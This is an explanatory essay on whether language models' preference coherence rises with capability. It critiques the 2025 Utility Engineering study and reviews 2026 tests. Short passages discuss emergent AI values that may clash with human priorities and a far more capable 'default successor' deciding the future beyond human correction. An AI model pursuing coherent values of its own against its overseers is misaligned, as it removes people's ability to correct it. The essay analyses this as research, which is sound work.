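# Extrapolating the growth of preference coherence in language models to far more capable AI systems

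## What preference coherence is, and what is being extrapolated

Preference coherence is the degree to which a chooser's choices are consistent with one another. Someone who picks tea over coffee, coffee over water and water over tea is choosing inconsistently, because no ranking of the three drinks would produce all three choices. Economists and philosophers developed the idea for people, and in the past few years researchers have applied it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

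*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reported that larger language models choose more consistently between described outcomes than smaller ones do. This finding can easily be extrapolated to the much bigger claim that AI systems far more capable than today's will have settled values, and that we can begin to learn those values now by questioning current models. The Center for AI Safety, where most of the study's authors work, makes part of this extrapolation in its *AI Safety Newsletter #48*. It argues that if models already show structured preferences, more advanced ones may show stronger forms of goal-directed behaviour.

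### Preferences and utility functions

A preference is a comparison that belongs to somebody. "Ana prefers X to Y" is a claim about Ana, unlike "X is better than Y," which is only about X and Y. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats human preferences as states of mind, but holds that machines, plants and institutions have no such states, so we can only reconstruct their preferences from their choices. One can adopt this usage for language models without agreeing that no machine could ever have states of mind. "The model prefers A to B" then means that the model usually picks A when a question offers both.

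Preferences are complete if, for any two outcomes, the chooser either prefers one or is indifferent between them. They have a gap if the chooser neither prefers one outcome nor is indifferent. The encyclopedia's example is a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. One way to distinguish indifference from a gap is to improve one option slightly. Someone indifferent between two coins will take whichever comes with an extra penny, but adding a penny to one option won't help the person in the example choose between the pyramids and the panda.

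Much of the evidence on language models comes from forced choices, questions that make the model pick one of two described outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues, for example, used "You receive a pet parrot" as one of their outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) points out that if preference is equated with choice, completeness holds automatically wherever the chooser has to choose. So a researcher who wants to measure completeness in a model must look at something else, such as how often the model gives the same answer when the order of the two options changes.

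Transitivity, the other basic condition, requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A violation is a preference cycle, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. A cycle can arise even when there is a reason for every choice. For example, a buyer might prefer car A to B for its speed, B to C for its safety, and C to A for its looks, because those are the features that stand out in each pairing. Decision theorists mostly count such cycles as a fault, partly because a trader could keep charging the buyer to swap each car for the one they prefer to it.

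A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that preferred outcomes get higher numbers and equally good ones get the same number. For a finite list of outcomes, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. For example, if a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the numbers 2, 1 and 0 describe her ranking, and so do 1000, 3 and −7. Only the order of the numbers matters, so we can't infer from them that she likes Cardiff twice as much as Bangkok, or that she likes any of the three cities.

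Now suppose she can choose between a certain trip to Bangkok and a coin toss that sends her to Cardiff on heads and Amsterdam on tails. Her ranking of the cities doesn't determine which she should choose. If Cardiff has a utility of 4 and Amsterdam 0, the toss averages 2. She should then choose the toss if Bangkok has a utility of 1, but Bangkok if it has a utility of 3, even though her ranking is the same in both cases.

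To learn more, we have to ask her to choose between Bangkok and a gamble that gives her either Cardiff or Amsterdam. We raise the chance of Cardiff until she has no preference, and suppose this happens at three quarters. If we assign 0 to Amsterdam and 1 to Cardiff, Bangkok must be ¼ × 0 + ¾ × 1 = ¾. We can still choose the zero and unit of the scale, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. If we assign 1 to Amsterdam and 5 to Cardiff instead, Bangkok is 4.

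That calculation assumes the expected utility property, which is that the chooser values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. For a gamble $L$ that yields outcome $o_i$ with probability $p_i$,

$$U(L) = \sum_i p_i\,U(o_i).$$

This is a further requirement, and complete and transitive preferences can fail to meet it. The traveller's coin toss should be worth ½ to her, less than Bangkok's ¾. If she chooses the toss over Bangkok anyway, no assignment of numbers can describe her as maximising expected utility, even though her ranking of cities and gambles may contain no cycles.

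People and other real decision-makers rarely meet any of these conditions exactly, so researchers treat coherence as a matter of degree. They measure how often preferences form cycles and how well a single utility function predicts the choices.

### How well values fit together, and what they favour

Reversing a perfectly coherent chooser's ranking produces another perfectly coherent chooser. If the utility function $U$ describes the first, then $-U$ describes the second, whose preferences are just as complete and transitive. The second also ranks gambles by expected utility, because negating the utility of every outcome negates the average. So a system that prefers a world without torture to a world full of it can be exactly as coherent as a system with the opposite preference.

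Decision theory's standard account of rationality is minimal, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and doesn't address which desires are appropriate. Even complete utility functions don't show which of two models "cares" more about an outcome, unless we add a further assumption. For example, two travellers can share the ranking above, and the same ¾ for Bangkok, when Cardiff is the dream of a lifetime for one and merely the least dreary option for the other.

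To find out what a system favours, one has to look at its preference ranking, because a high coherence score doesn't show this. Coherence is easy to mistake for good values because "coherent values" sounds like praise, and it often is when said of a person.

### What grows when a model grows

In pretraining, developers train a neural network on billions or trillions of examples of text and other material for weeks or months. This produces a base model with broad information that is still unrefined. In post-training, they refine it by training it further on chosen examples, or by rewarding outputs that people rate highly or that correctly solve a maths or coding problem. Either stage could shape which option the finished model picks in a forced choice.

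Scale is a model's size, measured by its number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network) or by the computation used to train it. Capability is what the model can do, and researchers often measure it with a benchmark score. Mazeika and colleagues plot much of their evidence against scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. A model generation is one round in a developer's series of releases, such as GPT-4 or GPT-5. Between generations, the developer may change the model's size, data and post-training all at once.

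For a long time these quantities rose together, so treating them as one did little harm, but they no longer move together. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), capability gains since January 2025 have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from size alone. Some of that computation goes into reasoning modes, in which a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Developers also use distillation, training a small "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", so that a model with few parameters can gain much of a large one's ability.

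"Coherence rises as models grow" could mean that coherence rises with parameter count, exam scores or release date, and each reading leads to a different forecast. If parameter count drives the rise, coherence should stop rising when developers stop making models bigger. If intermediate reasoning drives it, a small model that reasons before answering might be more coherent than a large one that answers immediately.

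### Stated and revealed choices

Economists distinguish stated preferences, what people say they would choose, from revealed preferences, what they actually choose when the choice has consequences. The two often differ. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) applies this distinction to language models, defining stated preferences as the principles a model gives in reply to general questions and revealed preferences as its decisions in concrete, detailed scenarios. One reason to expect similar gaps in models is that they learn from human writing, which is full of inconsistency and of people saying things for effect.

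Even a detailed scenario is still only a question, though. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the model must actually perform the task it picks, and objects that at least one earlier design described as revealed preference did not require this. If a model says it would rather write a poem than tidy a spreadsheet, a researcher applying this standard would offer it both tasks and have it do the one it chooses, rather than just record its answer.

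Mazeika and colleagues rely mainly on stated preferences. This is a sensible place to begin, since researchers can ask a model thousands of questions about states of the world that nobody could create in a laboratory. However, the answers do not directly show what a powerful system would do.

### Why the claim matters for successors

A default successor is an AI system, much more capable than today's, that would take over from humanity the decisions that shape the future. Developers would have built it by continuing roughly as they do now, with no special effort to make its values fit for that role. Whether it would be a worthy successor depends largely on what it would prefer once nobody could correct it. If coherent preferences emerge on their own as capability grows, and today's models already have the beginnings of them, then today's models give us an early look at what a default successor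 would value. But a statistical regularity in answers to multiple-choice questions is limited evidence for such a large conclusion, and people who have studied the regularity disagree about what it means.

Mazeika and colleagues take the growth of preference coherence as a warning. They argue that, by default, systems will keep acquiring whatever values emerge in training, and that those values may clash with human priorities. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing advanced AI, draws on their findings to raise a similar worry, that preference-like regularities appearing with scale may not match what developers meant to instil. Coherence makes such a mismatch more serious, because a system with scattered preferences will tend to make scattered mistakes, some of which cancel out, while one with a bad but consistent aim will favour that aim in every decision.

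Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that coherence is desirable, because trusting another agent requires confidence that its values are both coherent and reasonable, meaning within the range that a pluralistic society can accept. If an agent's values in one case had no bearing on its values in the next, then even acceptable choices in every case we had checked would give us no grounds for relying on it in a case we had not. A far more capable successor would face many unchecked cases. This argument is compatible with the warning about coherence, because coherence makes an agent's conduct in new situations predictable from its past conduct, and whether that is welcome or alarming depends on whether its values are decent.

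Some of the measured coherence may also come from the way it is measured. *Mind the Gap* (2026) points out that a forced choice between two options reduces strength of preference, indifference and uncertainty to a single answer, so an analyst may mistake an artifact of the questioning for a genuine preference. For example, a model with no real view on pet parrots still has to answer A or B. Ajayi and colleagues raise a related doubt, which they trace to earlier work in philosophy: fitting a utility function to a fixed set of choices is easy, and the real test is whether the values extend to new cases. To the extent that these doubts hold, there is less coherence to extrapolate.

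### The inference in four steps

The step from "larger models choose more consistently" to "we can begin to read our successors' values today" depends on four separate claims.

1. Preference coherence rises across the models that researchers have measured.
2. The rise continues far beyond those models, up to systems much more capable than any that exist.
3. The measured preferences guide what the systems do, as well as how they answer questions about preferences.
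4. Today's preferences tell us what the descendants of today's models will prefer.

The first claim is about measurement, and whether it is true may depend on which test of coherence one uses and on whether "larger" refers to parameters or ability. The second is a forecast. A child's height follows a fairly steady line between the ages of two and ten, but extending that line to age forty gives a poor estimate; one also needs to know something about how children grow. The third claim depends on whether a system's actions match its answers, which one can test on a single model without any trend.

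The fourth claim is about what systems prefer, while the first two are about how well their preferences fit together. It could fail even if the first three held. Each generation of a company's models might be more coherent than the last and act faithfully on its preferences, while changes in post-training gave each generation different preferences. Conversely, the same rough likes and dislikes could persist across generations without becoming more coherent. Even if all four claims were true, they would not establish whether the preferences were good.

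## The 2025 study that found coherence rising with scale

Most of the evidence that preference coherence rises across the models researchers have measured comes from one study. Mazeika and colleagues posted it in February 2025 and published a revised version later that year at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. They asked a few dozen models to make thousands of choices between pairs of outcomes, then checked how well a single utility function could account for each model's answers. The higher a model's score on the MMLU exam, the better a utility function tended to describe its choices.

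The result looks sound as a description of those models. It is less clear whether the stronger models have better-organised preferences or just answer questions more reliably. Deciding between these explanations requires knowing what each measure responds to.

### The questions and the models

The survey uses a list of 500 outcomes, each described in a sentence. Some happen to the model, such as receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Others happen to the world, such as an asteroid devastating the Earth, global poverty falling by 10%, or Japan granting citizenship to a selection of AIs. Each question presents two outcomes, labelled A and B, and asks "Which implied state of the world would you prefer?" The model may answer only with a letter.

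Mazeika and colleagues put each question to a model 20 times, ten times with the options in each order. They sampled at temperature 1, which means the model gives each answer as often as the probability it assigns to that answer. If the model picked the kayak in 16 of the 20 answers, they recorded an 80% preference for the kayak. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome A is, scores 50% for each outcome. They interpreted this as indifference.

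The 500 outcomes form 124,750 possible pairs, so asking about every pair 20 times would take about 2.5 million answers per model. The researchers instead asked about 8,965 pairs, roughly 7% of the total. They first compared each outcome with two others chosen at random and fitted provisional utilities to the answers. They then chose the next 500 pairs mainly from outcomes that had similar utilities and few comparisons so far, and repeated this process about 17 times. This reduces the number of questions needed because comparing outcomes with very different utilities, such as a new athletics record and an asteroid strike, adds little information. They tested the final utilities on separate pairs drawn at random.

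The number of models is slightly uncertain because the main text lists 18 open models and five proprietary ones, while an appendix lists 28 open models and the same five as those used for "most experiments." They range from half a billion parameters (Qwen2.5 0.5B) to 405 billion (Llama 3.1 405B), and include GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok 2. All are post-trained chat models.

### From answers to utilities

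A model that picks the kayak 80% of the time doesn't have a strict preference in the textbook sense, so the researchers needed a statistical version of a utility function. They used a Thurstonian model. It treats each outcome as having a score that varies from one comparison to the next, following a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. Whichever outcome has the higher score on a given occasion wins. The probability that a model picks $x$ over $y$ is then

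$$P(x \succ y) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x - \mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

Suppose the kayak has a mean of 1.0, a coffee mug has a mean of 0.4, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference between the means is 0.6 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the probability of choosing the kayak is $\Phi(0.6)$, or about 73%. A second chooser who likes each object just as much on average, but whose variances are both 0.125, is more decisive. The square root falls to 0.5 and the probability of choosing the kayak rises to $\Phi(1.2)$, or about 88%.

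Fitting the model means adjusting 1,000 numbers, a mean and a variance for each of the 500 outcomes, until the predicted percentages match the observed ones as closely as possible. Some patterns of choice can't be matched well. Suppose the car buyer with cyclic preferences makes the same three choices every time. The Thurstonian model gives a choice a probability above 50% only if the chosen car has the higher mean, and no three means can satisfy that for all three of her choices. The model must therefore give at least one of them a probability of 50% or less, even though she always makes it. So a good fit is evidence that the choices follow a single ranking.

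Any procedure that scores each option separately and picks the higher score will make transitive choices. A short program that counted the cheerful words in each sentence would do very well on a test of transitivity, though nobody would say it had values. Language models may not work that way, but a good fit doesn't show what the scores represent, so the argument depends more on the later tests, which cover gambles and means to an end.

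### Decisiveness, cycles and fit

Mazeika and colleagues report three basic measures and compare each with MMLU scores. They give correlations as percentages, where 100% means the points lie exactly on a rising line, −100% means they lie exactly on a falling line, and 0% means there is no linear relationship.

The study measures decisiveness as the average share of answers that go to the more popular outcome in each pair. Its correlation with MMLU is 87.3%. GPT-4o averages 90.3%, compared with 58.7% for a simulated chooser that answers at random. The random average is above 50% because 20 coin tosses rarely split ten and ten. The more common side comes up 11.8 times on average, so the effective floor of the scale is about 59%.

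The researchers treat decisiveness as a proxy for completeness, but the proxy is loose. In decision theory, someone who is indifferent between two coins has complete preferences about them, so a model can become more decisive without its preferences becoming more complete. They also interpret order effects as indifference. If a small model that always answers "A" is expressing indifference, its preferences could be just as complete as GPT-4o's. Improving one option slightly would help to tell indifference from a gap in the model's preferences, but they did not apply that test across the survey.

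To measure transitivity, the researchers drew random sets of three outcomes and calculated the probability of a preference cycle. The logarithm of this probability has a correlation of −78.7% with MMLU scores, and they report that the probability falls below 1% for the largest models. The downward trend is not in doubt, but the exact rates are uncertain because the reported figures don't quite agree. For GPT-4o and the random chooser, they give log probabilities of −1.61 and −0.484. If these are base-10 logarithms, as on their plot, the cycle rates are about 2.5% for GPT-4o and 33% for random answers. GPT-4o is among the highest scorers on MMLU in the survey, so 2.5% is hard to reconcile with "below 1%," and random answers should produce cycles 25% of the time. The appendix they cite for the sampling method doesn't describe it, so the cause of these discrepancies is unclear.

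The third measure is held-out accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the model more often picked the outcome with the higher fitted utility. Accuracy has a correlation of 75.6% with MMLU and reaches 92.0% for GPT-4o, against 50.3% for random answers. In the first version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues instead used cross-entropy, which is higher when the fitted utilities assign a lower probability to the model's actual choices. Its correlation with MMLU was −76.7%. Lower cross-entropy means a better fit, so both measures show the same trend.

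The comparison with random answers rules out the possibility that the choices of a model like GPT-4o are noise. But indifference leads to poor scores on all three measures, just as incoherence does. A chooser who is indifferent between all 500 outcomes is perfectly coherent, since a utility function that gives every outcome the same number describes her exactly. If a questionnaire forced her to choose, she might well toss a coin. She would then get the same results as the random chooser, with 59% decisiveness, 50% accuracy and many cycles. A model that merely had stronger preferences between outcomes would therefore score better on all three measures.

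The held-out pairs also vary in difficulty. Any reasonable set of utilities will predict that a model prefers less poverty to an asteroid strike, but a choice between a kayak and a horse is harder to predict. An accuracy of 92% on random pairs is an average over both kinds, so it depends on how many easy pairs the list of outcomes produces.

### What the cycle rate measures

Cycles seem like the most direct evidence of incoherence. The following calculations about what a falling cycle rate would mean are not from the study and rest on simplifying assumptions.

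Each of the three comparisons among A, B and C can go two ways, so random answers produce eight equally likely patterns. Two of these are cycles, one in each direction, so the cycle rate is 25%.

Now suppose that a chooser has a fixed ordering, A over B over C, and never changes it. On each comparison, however, the chooser gives the wrong answer with probability $e$, independently of the other comparisons. One of the two cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) requires exactly one mistake, on the pair A and C. The opposite cycle requires mistakes on the other two pairs and a correct answer on A and C. The total probability is

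$$e(1-e)^2 + e^2(1-e) = e(1-e).$$

With an error rate of one in ten, the chooser produces cycles 9% of the time, and with one in a hundred, about 1% of the time. At one in two, the chooser's answers are random, and the formula correctly gives 25%.

So a fall from 9% to 1% could happen without any change in the ordering, if the chooser made fewer slips. Its preferences would then be more transitive in a behavioural sense, but it would be wrong to infer that the chooser had formed a ranking it previously lacked.

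A single error rate is unrealistic, since people and models presumably make more errors when two outcomes are close. The Thurstonian model allows for this, and the conclusion still holds. If A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0, the scores are drawn anew for each comparison, and the difference between two scores has a standard deviation of 1, cycles occur about 4% of the time. Halving the standard deviation while keeping the same means lowers the rate to about one in 1,800.

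Pooling answers also lowers the cycle rate. If a model gives the wrong answer 30% of the time on any single question, cycles among single answers would occur 21% of the time. But if researchers take the majority of 20 independent answers for each pair, breaking ties at random, the majority is wrong only about 3% of the time, and cycles also occur about 3% of the time. Cycles among majorities can therefore be rare even when individual answers are often inconsistent. Mazeika and colleagues don't specify whether they counted cycles among majorities or worked from the percentages.

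None of this shows that noise is the whole explanation. The fitted utilities of small and large models differ, so the models don't all have exactly the same ordering, although noisy answers would also make the small models' utilities hard to estimate. It would help to check whether particular cycles recur. A buyer with three good reasons for her three choices will repeat the same cycle every time someone asks her, whereas cycles caused by slips will vary from one occasion to the next. With 20 answers for each pair, the data may already be enough to check this, but the study gives only the overall rate of cycles.

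If small models already have a ranking and larger ones just express it with fewer errors, the trend is growing reliability, which can't go past zero errors. But if only the larger models have rankings, something new appears as models improve, and later models might develop further new structure.

### Gambles and means to an end

The remaining tests require more than a ranking. Under the expected utility property, a gamble's utility equals the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its possible outcomes. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues presented models with gambles such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing, and estimated each gamble's utility from the models' choices between it and other options. They then compared this estimate with the weighted average of the outcomes' utilities. If $100 has a utility of 0.8 and nothing has a utility of −0.4, the gamble should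 have a utility of 0.2, and a fitted value of 0.5 would be an error of 0.3. The average size of this error falls as MMLU scores rise, with a correlation of −87.4%.

This test is more demanding than it may look, because a ranking of outcomes, like the traveller's ranking of cities, doesn't determine what a gamble between them is worth. In the first version of the paper, Mazeika and colleagues described utilities as fixed apart from the choice of zero and unit. They corrected this in later versions to say that preferences over outcomes determine only the order of utilities. The distances between utilities come from the Thurstonian model, which infers them from how consistently a model chooses one outcome over another. The test checks whether these distances agree with those inferred from gambles, which a transitive ranking doesn't guarantee.

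However, stronger models would also do better at it for less interesting reasons. If a model answers erratically, the fitted utilities of the gamble and of its outcomes will both be unreliable, and that alone will make them disagree. A model also has to understand what a 50% chance is before it can value one consistently. MMLU includes mathematics, so part of the correlation may reflect an ability to handle probabilities.

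The second kind of gamble, which Mazeika and colleagues call an implicit lottery, gives no probabilities. Their example is "A Democrat wins the U.S. presidency in 2028." They compared the utility of that outcome with the average utility of victories by individual candidates, and again the error shrinks as MMLU rises, with a correlation of −67.6%. They take this to mean that models draw on their knowledge of the world, since the gamble states no probabilities. That may be so, but the example has a simpler explanation. If a model likes all Democratic victories about equally, the general outcome and each specific one will have similar utilities. The average will then match the utility of the general outcome, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the candidates, and even if it assigns none.

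The test of instrumental value concerns outcomes valued for what they lead to. Mazeika and colleagues wrote 20 scenarios, each with two possible starting points and two possible endings. In one, Bob either works hard for a promotion or doesn't, and ends up either promoted or burnt out. His chance of promotion is 70% if he works hard and 20% if he doesn't. If promotion is worth 1 and burnout 0, someone who values hard work only for its results should value working hard at 0.7 and not working hard at 0.2. The researchers took a model's utilities for all four states and found the values for the two endings that brought all four numbers closest to this pattern. The remaining error correlates with MMLU scores at −55.6%, so it tends to be smaller in stronger models, though the trend is less regular than for the errors on gambles.

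This is one of the better-designed parts of the study because it includes a control. The control replaced the realistic probabilities with unrealistic ones, such as hard work making promotion less likely. The errors were then much larger, and they no longer fell as MMLU scores rose (the correlation was 13.4%). If the method could fit any four numbers to any probabilities, the change would have made no difference. The models' utilities for starting points therefore do match how things usually turn out in the real world.

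It is unclear whether the models value hard work *because* it leads to promotion. People write approvingly about both, and a model that had absorbed the two attitudes separately would give both high utilities. It would pass the test with the realistic probabilities and fail it with the others. An experiment could separate the two explanations by describing an invented world in which unfamiliar actions lead to familiar rewards, and checking whether the model values the actions accordingly.

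### Looking inside the network

All of these tests use a model's answers, but Mazeika and colleagues also looked at its internal activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes a text. They gave the model a single outcome to read and recorded the activations at each layer. They then trained a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the outcome's Thurstonian mean and variance. Finally, they checked how well the probe's predictions accounted for the model's choices between pairs of outcomes.

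The best probe did little better than chance in Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest of the three models in this comparison. Probes were more accurate in Llama 3.1 8B and more accurate still in Llama 3.3 70B, and in large models they came close to the accuracy of the utilities fitted directly to the answers. The probes' errors were also smaller in later layers.

When the model processes one outcome with no alternative beside it, its activations already contain the information that will predict its choices when an alternative appears, which the survey answers can't show. This fits better with the idea that the model evaluates each outcome separately and then compares the evaluations than with the idea that preferences form only when a question forces a choice.

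But a probe shows only that information is present in the activations, not that the model uses it. A capable model's activations presumably also encode whether a sentence's tone is pleasant and what most people would think of it. Either could correlate closely with the model's choices, so a probe could detect one of them and still predict the fitted utilities. Altering the activations along the probe's direction and checking whether the choices change would be more informative, but the study doesn't report such an experiment.

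Comparing probe results across model sizes also needs some caution. If the smallest model's answers are close to random, no probe could predict them. Larger models also have more activations at each layer, which gives a probe more to work with. The probe results therefore partly reflect the same fact, that small models answer erratically, and are only partly independent evidence about what is inside the large ones.

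In the February preprint, Mazeika and colleagues concluded that their results suggested the emergence of "genuine internal utilities." The conference version drops the word "genuine" and adds the comparison with random answers and a section on limitations. One limitation is that the questions never specify the background state of the world, so a model that treats cancer as already cured may assign little value to news of a cure. The central claims are otherwise the same.

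### What a survey of many models can show

The study compares models from seven developers at roughly one point in time, with the newest dating from December 2024. More capable models tended to score higher on measured coherence, and this pattern was not limited to one company's models. The study is also strong evidence that the more capable models do not choose between outcomes arbitrarily.

The strength of the relationship is uncertain. If there were 23 independent models, a 95% confidence interval around the 75.6% correlation for fit would run from about 50% to 89%. But the list includes seven sizes each of Qwen2.5 and Qwen1.5, and models in one family share much of their data and training, so the real uncertainty is wider.

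The study compared different models and did not observe any model becoming more coherent. Similarly, a survey of adults' heights on a single day would find that older people were shorter on average, partly because people shrink with age and partly because those born earlier never grew as tall. Llama 2 and Qwen1.5 are older families with weaker models, while Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 are newer and stronger. If developers had improved their post-training between the two generations in a way that made answers steadier, coherence would rise with MMLU across the whole sample, even if size made no difference within any family.

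Mazeika and colleagues call their horizontal axis "scale," but they plot an exam score on it. Some of the models they tested would help to separate size from exam score. Llama 2 70B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B have the same number of parameters but differ in data and training. The seven Qwen2.5 models differ in size, and presumably much less in everything else. If coherence varied a lot among the three Llamas and little among the Qwens, size would be a poor explanation. They report one correlation for the whole sample on each measure and don't break the results down by family.

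Every model on the list is a chat model, so the survey can't separate the effects of pretraining from those of post-training either. The researchers suspect that pretraining strongly influences the preferences themselves, since large models have similar utilities and are trained on overlapping data. But developers also train chat models to give steady, acceptable answers, and a company that builds a stronger model may put more work into this. Running the same survey on base models, and again after each stage of post-training, would show how much each stage adds to coherence.

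The two axes are also linked by format, since MMLU and the preference survey both use multiple-choice questions, with two options each in the survey. A model that mixes up which letter goes with which text will do badly on both, regardless of its knowledge or preferences. This probably matters most among the smallest models, those with about a billion parameters, which also do the most to make a correlation steep. Plotting coherence against a measure of ability that doesn't use lettered options would show how much of the relationship depends on the shared format.

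## Stricter tests of consistency on newer models

In 2026, several research groups tested the consistency of newer models more strictly than Mazeika and colleagues had. In most of these tests, the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences, which changed with the order of the options and with which alternatives were offered. Larger models did better on some tests and worse on others, so the newer evidence supports a simple link between size and coherence less strongly than the 2025 survey did.

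### Improving one outcome step by step

Someone who prefers one outcome to another should also prefer an improved version of the first outcome to the second. Suppose she prefers an ordinary kayak to a coffee mug, and a well-made kayak to an ordinary one. If she then picks the mug over the well-made kayak, her three choices form a cycle. Ajayi and colleagues built a test on this idea, using outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' list.

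For each of 146 outcomes, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote three weaker and three stronger versions by varying a single feature, such as how severe a recession is. These formed a seven-step "ladder" with the original in the middle. The researchers then screened the ladders with another model, GPT-5.5. They kept the 100 on which it nearly always preferred the higher of two steps, put all seven steps in the intended order, and found no strong evidence that other features also changed.

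They compared each step with the same 30 alternatives, 20 times per pair, with ten trials in each order. Each ladder has one curve of seven win counts for each alternative. A curve passes if it never falls, as with 2, 4, 7, 10, 13, 15 and 18 wins out of 20. If the fifth step won 9 times instead of 13, the curve would fail, because the fourth step won 10. The strict monotonicity score is the share of a model's 3,000 curves that pass.

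OpenAI's GPT-5.4 comes in three sizes. Nano, the smallest, passed on 25.3% of curves without reasoning and 58.2% with it. Mini passed on 54.1% and 74.3%, and Standard, the largest, on 41.3% and 58.6%. Mini scored higher than Standard in both settings, and Nano with reasoning scored higher than Standard without it. The table gives the scores for every model that Ajayi and colleagues ran in both settings, along with the share of curves with a statistically significant rising trend.

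| Model | Curves that never fall, reasoning off | Curves that never fall, reasoning on | Significant rising trend, reasoning off | Significant rising trend, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% | 86.1% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% | 82.3% | 70.0% |
| GPT-5.4 Standard | 41.3% | 58.6% | 77.2% | 66.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% | 63.5% | 58.0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% | 89.6% | 74.3% |
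| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% | 79.1% | 75.8% |

Ministral 3B, which has about three billion parameters and no reasoning mode, scored 58.2%, matching GPT-5.4 Standard with reasoning enabled. Ajayi and colleagues conclude that coherence doesn't emerge from capability. They also conjecture that distillation may make small models more coherent than the large models they were trained to imitate.

A flat curve also counts as a pass, though. A model's curve never falls if it prefers the alternative to all seven versions of the outcome, or if it prefers all seven versions to the alternative. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning has the highest score in the study and the smallest share of curves with a rising trend, and its average curve is nearly flat. Perhaps its views about which outcomes matter most are so firm that improving one by a few steps rarely changes its choice. That would be perfectly coherent,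 but we would learn very little from many of its passes.

In all six models, reasoning lowered the share of curves with a rising trend. The drop was 9 to 12 percentage points in the GPT-5.4 family. Flatter curves could therefore account for a good part of the gains from reasoning in Mini (20 points) and Standard (17 points), but a much smaller part of Nano's 33-point gain.

Sampling noise is a more obvious worry. A perfectly coherent chooser might have true chances of 10%, 20%, 35%, 50%, 65%, 75% and 90% of picking the seven steps. If she makes 20 independent choices at each step, only about 40% of her curves will pass, because chance alone will usually produce at least one fall. GPT-5.4 Standard without reasoning scores close to that.

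Noise is a weaker explanation for these falls than it seems, because Ajayi and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where a model always gives its most probable answer. Without reasoning, ten repeats of the same question should produce nearly identical answers, so the 20 trials provide little more information than asking the question once in each order of the options. A fall in such a curve therefore usually means that the model's answer changed when the outcome improved. With reasoning, noise may matter more, because small numerical differences can change the intermediate text. Ajayi and colleagues define two checks that would help to separate chance falls from real ones, one of which resamples the answers, but they give no results for either.

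Some real falls may also come from badly spaced ladders. A model that can't distinguish two neighbouring steps can't be expected to choose the higher one more often. GPT-5.5 judged all six steps to be clean improvements in only 9 of the original 146 ladders. Its verdict on another 115 was inconclusive, and the researchers did not exclude ladders for this reason.

Direct comparisons between the steps suggest that this is not the main problem. When a question offered two steps of the same ladder, models picked the higher one 97.3% of the time on average. Size does help here. Without reasoning, accuracy rises from 95.8% for Nano to 98.4% for Mini and 99.0% for Standard. The models can evidently recognise a better version of an outcome, but they often fail to apply that judgement when comparing the outcome with something unrelated.

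The same models look much more consistent on gentler measures, so most do respond to improvements, though unevenly. On average, the best-fitting curve that only rises or only falls accounts for 93% of the variation in win rates. Ajayi and colleagues also predicted held-out choices from the step number and the alternative. Their predictions gave a randomly chosen win a higher probability than a randomly chosen loss 91.8% of the time, compared with 66.4% when they shuffled the step numbers.

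The researchers argue that because the failures cluster by topic, generic noise can't explain them. With reasoning on, 89% of curves about "life and species" passed, but only 43% of those about religion. However, the final set has four ladders on life and species and only one on religion, so the wording of that one ladder could explain the lower pass rate.

### One ranking or several

If many of the falls are real, a model might have a single ranking with an unusual kind of noise, or no single ranking at all. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) argue in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* that models have several rankings and switch between them.

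The researchers tested seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on four lists of 50 items each. The models had to choose the funnier of two jokes, the larger of two US cities, and the isotope with the longer half-life. They also had to choose which of two people to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, with characters taken from the Moral Machine, a large online survey of such dilemmas. The researchers asked about every pair in four wordings and both orders.

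Their main test uses a condition called strong stochastic transitivity. If a chooser picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, then

$$P(A \succ C) \ge \max\{P(A \succ B),\ P(B \succ C)\}.$$

For example, if A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time, A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A genuine fall in a ladder curve breaks this condition, because if a well-made kayak nearly always beats an ordinary one, it should beat the mug at least as often as the ordinary one does.

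Chawla and colleagues compared the size of the violations with what sampling error would produce if the answers came from a single ranking with ordinary noise. The violations were larger than that in nearly every case, including when the researchers held the wording and order fixed. The average excess was between 0.02 and 9 percentage points, depending on the model and task.

Their conclusion that no single ordering can explain the choices, whatever the noise, goes too far because they assume that the noise has the same distribution for every item. The Thurstonian model that Mazeika and colleagues fitted gives each outcome its own variance, and unequal variances can break strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose A, B and C have means of 1, 0.5 and 0, and variances of 0.01, 0.01 and 9. A then beats B 99.98% of the time, and B beats C 57% of the time. Under strong stochastic transitivity, A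 should beat C at least 99.98% of the time, but it does so only 63% of the time because C's score varies so much that it often exceeds both of the others. An outcome that a model interprets differently on different occasions might have a high variance like C's.

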